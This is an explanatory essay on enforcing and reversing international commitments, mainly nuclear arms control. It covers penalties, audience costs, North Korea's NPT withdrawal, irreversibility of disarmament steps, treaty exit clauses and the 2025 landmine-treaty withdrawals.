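A promise binds only if someone is ready to impose the loss. The simplest penalty, and often the most dependable, is that the other side stops keeping its half of the bargain. If the government builds its missiles, the neighbour restores the defences it had cut. The neighbour needs nobody's permission to do this, and it has good reason to because the defences also make it safer. This is the main penalty in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, and it can be enough.

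Retaliation works only if each side was giving the other something. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, which compares how treaties hold states to account, contrasts trade with human rights. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions, so a member that breaks a commitment risks losing its own benefits, and the member it harmed has a reason to bring a claim. A government that tortures its own citizens takes nothing comparable from the other parties to a human rights treaty, and they would gain nothing by torturing their own citizens in response. Human rights treaties rely instead on reports, monitoring and complaints from individuals.

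A one-sided pledge has the same weakness, because the other side has made no concession it could take back. Retaliation is also awkward in treaties with many members. If one member of a disarmament treaty builds the forbidden weapon, the others can retaliate in kind only by building it too, which harms all the members that kept their word.

Whether the violator can absorb the loss depends on how far ahead it is by the time the others react. If the missiles give it a lasting advantage, it may be content to lose the agreement and enter an arms race in which it is already ahead.

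### Sanctions and force

Outsiders can add to the penalty, but usually at some expense to themselves. A country that stops trading with the violator loses that trade, perhaps to a competitor, so each government would rather leave sanctions to the others. Binding United Nations sanctions need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, so any one of those five can protect a violator. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem by providing that sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used this procedure in 2025.

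Sanctions hurt most when the violator depends on trade with the countries imposing them and cannot find other partners. Even then, the people who chose to violate the commitment may not suffer. A ruler who controls scarce fuel and foreign currency can keep the army supplied while civilians face shortages.

Force can threaten the ruler directly, but it puts the attacker's soldiers and cities at risk. That risk grows as the violator arms, so the threat of force tends to weaken as the violation succeeds. An attacker can also target the wrong state, as the invasion of Iraq showed. A state that expects to be attacked whether or not it complies has nothing more to lose by violating.

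### A damaged reputation

Other states can punish a violator without coordinating, by no longer believing it. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, looked for this effect in a survey experiment in the United States, with a hypothetical scenario in which China and Japan built up their forces. Breaking a commitment to peace made respondents less willing to believe the country's later commitments, and Takei found that this was especially so for a rival. That may be surprising, since people presumably distrust a rival already and it might therefore have less to lose.

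Lost credibility hurts a state only if it later needs to be believed. Takei's respondents still wanted to cooperate on matters of shared concern with countries they did not find credible on other issues. Governments do the same. For example, two states that distrust each other over missiles may both still want a fishing agreement. A violator has much more to lose if it plans to keep negotiating for decades than if it expects to become strong enough not to need anyone's trust, as Patell and Guest fear a state with a decisive lead in AI might.

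### Punishment at home

Leaders may care more about their own jobs than about their country's reputation. *Audience costs* are what a leader loses at home by failing to act on a public commitment. Voters impose these costs in a democracy, while the leader's colleagues may impose them in other systems. Quek cites several studies suggesting that audience costs matter in authoritarian states too.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval at home when they back down from a threat. Its survey experiments compared reactions to a leader who made a threat and then backed down with reactions to one who stayed out of the dispute. The leader who backed down lost approval under a wide range of conditions. The loss grew as the crisis escalated and was clearest among politically active citizens. Tomz also found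 preliminary evidence that people disapproved because of the damage to the country's or the leader's reputation abroad.

A leader who backs down from a threat loses support compared with one who never made it, but once the threat is made, staying silent is no longer an option. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore also compared backing down with fighting a war and losing it. A leader who expects to be punished for breaking a commitment may still break it if keeping it looks worse. They add that Tomz found no evidence that presidents can control the size of the audience cost, which is a problem for leaders who want to make their commitments more binding by raising it.

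It is also uncertain what the public is punishing. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post about another survey experiment by the researchers who ran it, argues that people who read about a leader backing down conclude that the leader is incompetent. In the experiment, this accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than the leader's inconsistency did. If this is right, a leader who breaks a promise skilfully and can give a plausible reason may lose little approval.

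Many people also care more about the policy than about the promise. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) tested this with international trade agreements. People with firm views for or against trade restrictions reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement. The broken agreement mattered mainly to people who had no opinion on the restrictions, who are also the least likely to follow the subject.

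The difficulty is worse for promises of restraint. If the missile government breaks its promise, much of its public may be pleased to have the missiles. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that hawkish publics are common and unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary. He cites some experiments that found weaker audience costs for assurances than for threats, and others that found none for assurances. Allies might punish the violator instead, but only if it values them, they disapprove of what it did, and they could leave it without serious harm to themselves.

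The evidence is mixed. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, ran survey experiments in the United States and found that foreign criticism moved public opinion in favour of complying with the Paris Agreement, which relies on social pressure for enforcement. Foreign criticism can therefore create some pressure at home, at least over a climate promise, which the public can keep without fear of being left defenceless. But surveys cannot show whether leaders act on public opinion. Trachtenberg, in a study cited by Quek, examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

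### Deposits and hostages

A state can avoid relying on others' willingness to punish it by giving them control of something valuable in advance. Rulers once used hostages for this. After the peace of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1748, Britain sent two noblemen to France to be held until it had returned Cape Breton Island. Money is more convenient, and the holder can act at once without persuading anyone to join in.

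Both sides need a third party they trust to hold the deposit, because a rival holding it may invent a violation in order to keep it. Governments can also lose assets they never meant as a deposit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia kept fighting, and other governments now have a reason to keep less of their money where Western governments can freeze it. A large enough deposit might still hold a state to its commitment, but the states that most need this constraint are the least likely to offer a deposit.

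### Do penalties make treaties work?

If what a violator stands to lose matters, treaties that provide for penalties should work better than those that do not. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test so far in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, and statistically combined the results of 82.

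Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers. The summary reports no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. It also compares procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement in these treaties. Only enforcement, meaning measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions, was associated with better results.

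The result fits the idea that a promise needs a penalty behind it, but it is weaker than it sounds:

- States do not join treaties at random, and those that accept penalties may be the ones that already intended to comply. The same problem lies behind an older quarrel over whether treaties constrain their members or only screen out the unwilling. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that they can do both.
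- To compare very different outcomes, such as tariffs and child labour, the team converted everything into Z-statistics. These show how clearly a study distinguishes an effect from zero, which depends partly on how much data it had, so they are a poor guide to how much good a treaty did.
- The review covers only treaties among more than two countries. It therefore leaves out SALT I and most of the other famous arms control agreements.
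- The studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than when they measured from its ratification or entry into force. That is awkward for an explanation based on formal penalties, which normally apply only once a treaty is in force.

Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. They also say that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The finding on transparency doesn't show that monitoring is useless, because in Coe and Vaynman's model detection deters only because a penalty follows. A treaty with monitoring and no penalty could therefore easily look no better than one with neither.

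### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, raised this problem in 1961 in an essay called *After Detection—What?* Arms control experts were then arguing about seismometers and inspection quotas. Iklé replied that a government thinking of cheating considers what the other side will do if it is caught. He argued that no one should sign an agreement without expecting to be able to respond effectively to a violation, politically as well as militarily.

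He saw several reasons to doubt that the response would come. The evidence may satisfy experts without convincing anyone else. A democracy that has cut its defences may not want to hear that it has to pay for them again, and world opinion is too changeable to depend on. Britain's experience in the 1930s supports his view. The government knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, but Stanley Baldwin, then prime minister, told Parliament in 1936 that campaigning for rearmament a few years earlier would have meant certain defeat in an election.

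In the previous section's numerical example from Coe and Vaynman's model, an 8 per cent chance of detection in each period was enough to deter cheating, assuming that detection always ended the deal. If the other side acted on only half of the violations it detected, the chance of detection would have to be about 16 per cent. If it acted on one in ten, the chance would have to be about 82 per cent. If it acted on fewer than about 8 per cent, even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

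North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a hard test of Iklé's argument, because detection worked. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused their request to visit two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. The Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its notice that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

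In 1994 the United States considered bombing the nuclear site at Yongbyon, at the risk of a war that could have devastated Seoul. Instead it made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council, which took no action. The Council first imposed sanctions under its binding powers in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

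Almost every possible penalty was weak here. South Korea and Japan could have responded in kind only by leaving the treaty and building bombs themselves, which would have put their alliances with the United States at risk. China, North Korea's main trading partner, had a veto and feared a collapse on its border. Force was too dangerous. North Korea's rulers faced no voters and had little reputation to protect. They could lose the oil and the unfinished reactors, but the United States and its partners had already stopped the oil in November 2002, so North Korea had little more to lose by taking the final step in January. The right to withdraw also made the offence less clear, since governments could argue over whether a state that had broken the treaty could then lawfully leave it.

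Penalties had some effect at first. In 1994, North Korea faced the danger of war and sanctions and was offered oil and reactors, and for the next eight years Yongbyon produced no new plutonium. Later sanctions were severe, but they came after North Korea had the bomb. By the end of 2017, they banned its coal exports and capped its fuel imports, but it had already carried out six nuclear tests. If the Security Council had been certain to impose the same sanctions in 1993, North Korea might have decided differently, although a government that thinks its survival depends on a weapon may accept almost any penalty for it.

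### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Most theory about costly signals comes from research on threats, and Yoder argues that it applies poorly to promises of restraint. A leader who publicly threatens war and means it risks nothing by accepting a penalty for backing down, because he expects to carry out the threat. He can therefore accept as large a penalty as he likes, while a bluffer who copies him takes a serious risk. The troops he moves to the border to support his threat will also help him if war comes.

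The usual ways for an honest government to reassure its neighbour are to cut its forces, accept an arms control agreement that favours the other side, or buy defensive weapons even when offensive ones would protect it better. Each may leave it more exposed to the neighbour or to a third state that has promised nothing. A public commitment to peace may also make it harder to use force against that third state. An honest government may therefore offer only modest concessions, which a dishonest one can easily copy, so the neighbour learns little from them.

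Growing power makes a state's promise of restraint harder to believe, but it makes a threat more believable, because a state willing to fight over an island today will be even more willing when it is stronger. Yoder argues that American observers found China's cooperative conduct in the early 2000s hard to interpret because a hostile China would have behaved the same way while it was weak.

Threats are also clearer about their subject. A state making demands wants its opponent to know what it values most, so that it gets concessions on that. A state that wants to hide its ambitions has reason to obscure what it values. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany claimed that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. China may say that its claims in the South China Sea are about national identity, which would matter much less to the United States than an attempt to control the shipping routes. China's conduct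 so far could fit either aim.

Yoder infers which signals are available mainly from those scholars have discussed. He acknowledges that how often states tie their hands or sink costs is an empirical question, and a count of actual reassurances might give a different result. His argument is also strongest for one-sided gestures. If the neighbour gives up its missiles at the same time, the honest government loses less by giving up its own, though it remains exposed to anyone outside the agreement.

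He does not think reassurance is impossible. One remedy he discusses is for the worried state to keep up limited opposition whatever the other side does. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, since it will meet some resistance anyway, and is more likely to reveal its hostility. But an honest state has to put up with the same resistance.

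## How hard is it to go back?

Penalties do little to restrain a government that is willing to accept them, but that government may still need years to get the weapon it wants. Suppose the missile government has closed its programme. It could be building missiles again within weeks of changing its mind if it only locked the factory and kept the machine tools, but it might need five years if it sold the tools, demolished the engine test stands and let the engineers find other jobs.

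*Reversal time* is how long a state needs, after deciding to abandon a commitment, to have the forbidden capability in usable form. A rich state can shorten it by spending more.

### What "irreversible" has meant

The term "irreversibility" entered arms control when the United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of warheads and neither wanted the other to put the uranium and plutonium into new ones. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set up a working group on safeguards, transparency and irreversibility. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the term's definitions from there. In 1994 irreversibility meant only that material declared surplus to military needs did not go back into weapons, so a country could meet the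 standard while making new plutonium for new warheads. Russia ended the group's work in the autumn of 1995, after the two sides failed to agree on how to account for their warheads.

At their 2000 conference, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on thirteen "practical steps", the fifth of which applied the principle of irreversibility to nuclear disarmament and arms control. In 2010 they committed to applying the principle when carrying out their treaty obligations. Neither conference's document defined irreversibility. The word is flexible enough that diplomats have demanded North Korea's "irreversible" disarmament, while Kim Jong Un declared in 2022 that his country's status as a nuclear power was irreversible.

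In 2011 VERTIC, a British research group that specialises in verification, published a more usable description of irreversibility, based on the costs and difficulty of reversal. It placed five possible end states along a spectrum, from a country that has taken its warheads apart but kept the components to one that has given up both the weapons and the means of producing them. A 2018 paper from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of governments with and without nuclear weapons, added the time that rebuilding would take and the likelihood that others would detect it.

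The chance of detection depends partly on how long the reversal takes. If outsiders have a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret rebuilding effort, they have about a 14 per cent chance of noticing one that takes three months and about a 95 per cent chance of noticing one that takes five years. But detection also depends on satellites and inspectors, which belong to the test of observability, so counting it under both tests would credit a well-inspected promise twice.

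### A matter of degree

No known step makes rearmament impossible. The Manhattan Project produced the first nuclear weapons in about four years, starting with almost no infrastructure. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford (2024), a former American official responsible for nonproliferation, points out that a second attempt would be much easier, since everyone now knows it can be done. Other states can still reasonably ask how long rearmament would take and how much it would cost.

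Governments often disagree about how hard a commitment must be to reverse. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mainly by turning it into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant ran far over budget, and in 2016 the Obama administration moved to cancel it and to dilute and bury the plutonium instead. Russia objected that someone could dig it up again. Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, attribute the American plant's failure more to project management than to science, because other countries already make such fuel.

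In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences had suggested a sensible standard for settling such arguments, which was to make weapons plutonium about as hard to use as the plutonium in spent fuel from civilian power stations. The world has much more of the civilian plutonium, so making the military plutonium any harder to recover would gain little. The same reasoning applies to other promises, since closing one route to a weapon adds little if an equally easy one stays open.

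A commitment can also be easy to check and easy to reverse. If inspectors watched a store of intact warheads by camera around the clock, they would see the owner putting the warheads back on missiles, but the cameras would not slow the work. A state that secretly demolished a secret plant would set itself back years but reassure nobody. France did better when it dismantled its plants for making weapons material and its Pacific test site, and let outsiders visit both. North Korea invited journalists but no technical observers to watch it destroy its Punggye-ri test site in 2018, and others now suspect it of rebuilding the site.

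### Plant and material

Physical, human, legal and political barriers can make it harder for a state to regain a capability it gave up. The physical barrier is the plant and material it would have to replace, and the human barrier is the skill it has lost. The legal barrier consists of the obligations and procedures that apply to leaving, and the political barrier is whatever makes its leaders unwilling to go back. Physical and human barriers slow a government even after it has decided to go back, while legal and political barriers mainly affect whether it decides to.

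Fissile material has historically been among the hardest parts of a nuclear weapon to get. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia blended 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium down into fuel for American power stations, which was affordable because the fuel had a market. To use that uranium in weapons again, Russia would have had to re-enrich it, and it could not do so once the fuel was in American reactors.

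A commitment to destroy a plant may leave part of it standing. US-Russian treaties generally required the owner to destroy only the parts of a site that served the banned activity, and let it abandon the rest or convert it to another use. Somebody assessing the missile government's demolished factory should therefore ask which of the destroyed parts would take longest to replace. If that is a machine any supplier can deliver in a month, the demolition does little to make reversal hard. Parties to the same agreement may also differ in how fast they can go back, as the United States and Iran did under the 2015 nuclear agreement.

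### How a weapons complex decays

Plant can outlast the people who know how to use it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system of four connected things:

- materials, such as factories, warheads and plutonium
- competencies, meaning what people know how to do
- meanings, the shared beliefs about what the weapons are for and why they are legitimate
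- institutions, such as laboratories, military commands and career paths

To hold the system together, people have to keep funding programmes, training recruits, refurbishing weapons and persuading politicians. When this work stops, the links between the parts break first. Ritchie borrows the term *weak decline* for the stage when production has stopped but the parts survive and could be reconnected fairly easily. A paused AI programme would be at this stage if its owner kept the computers and the staff. *Strong decline* comes later, when the experts have retired or died, the records are lost and the equipment has been scrapped. Rebuilding is still possible then, but it means reinventing much of the system.

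Much of what weapons makers know is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing the work and can't fully write down. A machinist learns to shape plutonium from another machinist. If a generation passes without anyone doing this work, later machinists have to rediscover the craft by trial and error, which is slow and expensive however good the manuals are.

Ritchie's main evidence is the decline of the American nuclear weapons complex after the Cold War, which happened without any decision to dismantle it. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons because the Soviet threat had gone. Ambitious officers then avoided nuclear careers, and the laboratories had trouble filling senior posts. Safety and environmental failures closed plants. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado left the government little choice but to stop making warheads for its newest submarine missile, and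 officials estimated that setting up the plant's work elsewhere would take at least twelve years.

Nuclear testing is the more telling case because the government tried to stay ready to resume it. The United States last carried out an explosive test in 1992, and a presidential directive the next year required it to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. It kept staff at the Nevada site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired experts it could call on. But in 2021 a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the United States would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired Los Alamos official cited in the report thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

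Ritchie concludes that a disarmed state would find it very difficult to stay ready to rebuild, partly because it would have less reason to spend the money. That seems plausible, but some of the evidence comes from people who opposed the test ban or wanted more money for the laboratories, so they had reason to make the decay sound severe. The United States also stopped the decline before it went too far by paying for new laboratories and computer simulations. It never disarmed, so its experience shows only how skills fade in a country that still employs thousands of weapons experts.

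The argument is also stronger for advanced weapons than for crude ones. Ritchie accepts that a simple fission bomb dropped from an aircraft would be much easier to recreate than a small thermonuclear warhead for a missile, and that a civilian nuclear industry would keep some of the skills alive. A neighbour that fears ten crude bombs would therefore be only partly reassured by the loss of the more advanced skills.

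Skills also take decades to fade, and until then the people who have them may take them elsewhere. After South Africa gave up its small arsenal, sixteen former weapons experts threatened to sell what they knew, but later admitted they were bluffing to get better retirement terms. After the Soviet collapse, the United States and its partners funded civilian research by weapons scientists to keep them from working for other governments.

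### Nine steps towards disarmament

Mayhew and colleagues estimate how much each of nine steps would slow a state that wanted its nuclear weapons back. They take rearming to mean producing ten or more weapons, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. A *pit* is the shaped plutonium or uranium core of a warhead.

| Step | Estimated time to reverse | Difficulty of verification | Effect on irreversibility |
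|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove warheads and disable delivery systems | No figure; technically fairly easy | Satellites may see a large-scale reversal, but checking converted missiles and aircraft means looking inside each one | Limited |
| 2. Monitor stored warheads and pits | No figure; technically easy | Storage sites are among the most secret of all, but agreed monitoring would detect misuse | Limited |
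| 3. Destroy pits | Years, depending on scale; months to a year if a pit factory still works | Inspectors need equipment that confirms what is inside without revealing the design | Moderate |
| 4. Stop producing pits | Adds months or years for 10–100 pits, and perhaps as long again for the weapons | Secret production may escape even fairly intrusive inspection | Moderate |
| 5. Destroy or disable pit factories | Several years | Inspectors can confirm closure at known sites, but small secret workshops are hard to find | Significant |
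| 6. Dispose of weapons-usable material | Adds at least two to five years | Monitors have already followed the blending of uranium; states disagree over methods for plutonium | Significant |
| 7. Destroy or disable military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Adds about five years, less if the state has a large civilian industry | Converted plants would need continuing inspections like the IAEA's | Significant |
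| 8. Stop investing in weapons design laboratories | No figure | Difficult and never fully reliable, because related civilian research continues | Significant |
| 9. Destroy all such enrichment and reprocessing plants, civilian ones included | Adds five to ten years or more for a few dozen weapons | Easy at a known site, very hard for a whole country | Significant |

The figures are expert judgements. They cannot simply be added up, because a state that had taken every step could rebuild its enrichment plant and its pit factory at the same time. Its reversal time would be closer to that of the slowest job than to the total. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it concerns a few dozen weapons.

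A large state that put all its effort into rearming might need less time than the five to ten years in the last row. In the Manhattan Project, the United States, then the richest country in the world, went from almost nothing to its first bombs in four years. But a state would have trouble hiding an effort on that scale.

Reversal time also depends on the threshold of ten weapons. Mayhew and colleagues acknowledge that a state could build a few weapons sooner, and that around ten might be highly consequential if no others existed. A more useful measure is the time needed to build the smallest arsenal that would force neighbouring states to respond differently, which could be fewer than ten weapons.

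The most effective step, closing every enrichment and reprocessing plant, is also the one states are least likely to accept. It would force many countries to replace their nuclear power stations, on top of the expense of disarming. Steps in the middle of the table can take longer to carry out than to reverse. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that even the fastest ways of disposing of plutonium would take at least a decade.

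Mayhew and colleagues also consulted officials from three of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and from fourteen other states. None of the officials from the other states would accept anything less than a binding, verifiable treaty as assurance that military enrichment and reprocessing plants were gone. One respondent from a nuclear power said that a change in national policy could reverse any method of removing material from weapons programmes.

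### How treaties let their members leave

If a treaty allows withdrawal, going back on it is unlawful only until a member withdraws. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty and New START all contain much the same withdrawal clause. It lets a member leave if that member itself decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country".

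Rodgers and Williams show how broadly states can interpret treaty clauses that allow withdrawal after "extraordinary events". In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing efforts by other states and groups to acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction. It used the INF Treaty's clause in 2019 to respond to Russian violations, and North Korea used the clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. When Russia concluded New START, it announced, before the treaty was in force, that a build-up of American missile defences could count as an extraordinary event and justify withdrawal.

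The remaining obstacle is the notice period, which is three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and six months in many other treaties. It gives the other members some warning, but the departing state can use the time to prepare. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

Omitting an exit clause can make a treaty harder to leave without making its members comply. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, has no exit clause. When North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the UN Secretary-General took the view that it could not unless every other member agreed. North Korea therefore remained a member, but this did little for the rights of North Koreans.

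States withdraw from treaties fairly often. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, though this is a small fraction of the number of times states joined such treaties. The total is a poor guide to the risk for any one commitment, because a state that leaves an old convention for its replacement counts the same as one that leaves to rearm.

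### The landmine withdrawals of 2025

The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines looked far more secure than most arms control agreements. More than 160 states had joined it, campaigners had made the weapon widely known for its cruelty to civilians, and members had to destroy their stocks within four years. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

In 2025 five members of the convention that border Russia, which never joined, decided to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The convention requires six months' notice, so the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026. Little political resistance to leaving remained by the time the countries gave notice. Finland's parliament, for example, voted to leave by 157 to 18.

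The physical barrier was only slightly stronger. The governments had destroyed their stocks and needed new mines, but mines are cheap and simple. Before their withdrawals took effect, Finland and Lithuania were discussing production in 2026. If the governments had given up something that takes ten years to rebuild, the votes to withdraw would have mattered much less to their neighbours in the short run.

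One unusual rule may have encouraged the five to leave early. If a departing state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, it remains bound until the war ends. The rule was meant to hold states to their promise when it mattered most, but it probably gave governments that expected to need mines a reason to leave in peacetime. Ukraine, already at war, told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

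### Why an exit can make a promise stronger

Many states will not sign an agreement they cannot leave, because nobody can predict how the world will change over twenty years and they want to be able to respond. They also want the other side's restraint to last. Rodgers and Williams call this conflict the *irreversibility paradox*.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, analyse a milder remedy, the *escape clause*. It lets a member break a rule temporarily, if it accepts a penalty, without leaving the agreement. They study trade, where a government may face sudden pressure to protect an industry at times it cannot predict.

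The loss a government takes by using the escape clause has to fall within a certain range. Suppose a government would gain 2 by breaking a tariff rule in an ordinary year and 8 in a year when imports were ruining a major industry. If the loss is 1, the government will use the clause every year and the rule won't constrain it. If the loss is 9, it will never use the clause, and in a bad year it may cheat or leave the agreement instead. If the loss is between 2 and 8, it will use the clause only in bad years and then go back to complying. More governments will sign on those terms, and fewer will have to leave.

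Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties That Bind*, argues that states unsure how an agreement will divide the gains can sign for a limited period, learn from experience and then renegotiate. Her case study is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 some countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them for ever, so the treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide on its future. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. In a later study of a random sample of agreements, Koremenos found that limited terms were more common where the parties faced more uncertainty.

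Rodgers and Williams go further and conclude from six cases that the more flexible agreements lasted longer, but the cases don't support this very well. The Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty and New START have the same withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why one outlasted another. The INF Treaty had no end date and lasted 31 years, while New START had one and lasted 15. They describe only the Biological Weapons Convention as still in force and working relatively well. It has no verification, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale from the start, which suggests that an agreement may survive because it is easy to ignore.

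Escape clauses also suit tariffs better than weapons. If a government raises a tariff for a year and then lowers it, its trading partners lose some money. If a government could suspend a missile ban for a year, its neighbour would face finished missiles at the end of it. Suspension could work for weapons if rebuilding were slow, because the neighbour would have time to respond. Otherwise, an escape clause only legalises the sudden shift in power that the ban was meant to prevent.

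### The case for staying able to go back

Ford thinks irreversibility is often the wrong aim. He argues that states acquire nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, and that a state that could never rearm might have no way to respond if a mortal threat returned. In his view, no one would be morally obliged to accept disarmament that amounted to a "suicide pact".

Ford's best historical example is the American warhead reserve. After the Cold War, the United States took thousands of warheads out of service and dismantled many of them, but it kept some intact in storage in case relations with Russia soured. Ford argues that without this reserve, the country would have cut its deployed forces much more slowly and might have stopped sooner. That is believable, since officials at the time openly described their policy as a hedge against an uncertain future.

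When the United States and Russia agreed in 2002 to reduce their deployed warheads without having to destroy any, a group of states pressing for disarmament complained that the cuts were not irreversible and did not count warheads in storage. Stored warheads can return to service quickly, which reassures their owner and worries other states. Keeping such a reserve can make a deep cut possible, but other states have good reason to treat the cut as smaller than it looks.

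Ford also argues that a state that cannot rebuild its arsenal may encourage rivals to expand theirs. After the Cold War, the United States shrank its weapons industry until it could maintain its arsenal but not produce many additional weapons. He fears that this has encouraged Russia and China to expand their forces, knowing that the Americans would struggle to keep up. The argument makes sense, since a ready factory can deter an arms race without producing anything. But he offers no evidence about how either country made its decisions, and Russia has long complained about American missile defences, which would give it a reason to build more weapons whatever American factories could produce.

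Some supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons have wanted to rely on countries' ability to rearm. The US government's Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed spreading internationally controlled nuclear plants among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs. Jonathan Schell's book *The Abolition* (1984) proposed that each former nuclear power stay able to rebuild its arsenal if another did. Mayhew and colleagues likewise think the strongest sanction against a violator would be the prospect of others rearming too.

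Ford himself doubts that this would work, and cites Schelling. In a 2009 essay, Schelling argued that if a dozen countries kept plans to rebuild at top speed, any serious crisis could start a race, and whoever finished first could threaten or attack the rest. Equal reversal times would not remove that danger if they were short, because a lead of a few weeks could be decisive. Ritchie's account of decay raises another difficulty, because each country would have to keep its bomb-makers in practice even though nobody wanted them to build bombs. Their skills would fade at different rates, and no government could be sure how far behind the others it had fallen.

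Longer reversal times for everyone would reduce the danger of a race. They would also leave the other states defenceless for longer if one cheated, so they are safest where outsiders can detect cheating early.

Ford and his opponents disagree less about the political barrier than they seem to. He observes that lasting nuclear restraint has usually come with some larger political change. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rivalry as they replaced military governments with elected ones, and South Africa disarmed as apartheid and the Communist threat in its region were both ending. Rodgers and Williams quote the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig, who thinks that limits on producing plutonium held because neither the United States nor Russia needed more. A promise that lasts for that reason is secure only while there is no demand for what it restricts. Finland, for example, didn't need landmines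 in 2012 but decided in 2025 that it did.

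## Combining the three tests into one assessment

A promise can do well on one test and badly on another. Cameras on stored warheads, for example, make compliance easy to see but don't make reversal harder. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a promise has to judge how far strength on one test makes up for weakness on another. The answer depends largely on how much the state would gain by breaking the promise, which none of the three tests measures.

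### Five steps

1. Write down the exact words of the promise and list everyone it binds.
2. Name the act that would break it, in terms an outsider could check.
3. Apply each test to each party separately.
4. Treat covert violation and open withdrawal as different cases.
5. State what evidence would change the verdict.

The wording comes first because a government can test the limits of a vague term. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and agreed to put new early-warning radars only along the edge of their territory, facing outward. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the Soviet Union built some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the edge. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to put another near Krasnoyarsk,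 about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. Soviet officials claimed it tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

Who made the promise matters just as much. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO's rules, barred governments from imposing import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, the Nixon administration's lawyers came up with an arrangement in which Japanese companies "voluntarily" limited their sales. The treaty bound governments, and none had officially imposed a quota.

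The second step requires an act that outsiders can recognise. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the ABM Treaty's ban on testing "components". A special legal unit in the Pentagon checked each test against detailed rules to ensure that the device could not work as a component. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and Soviet observers could not necessarily see the limits on a device's power or design that made a test lawful. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on those terms.

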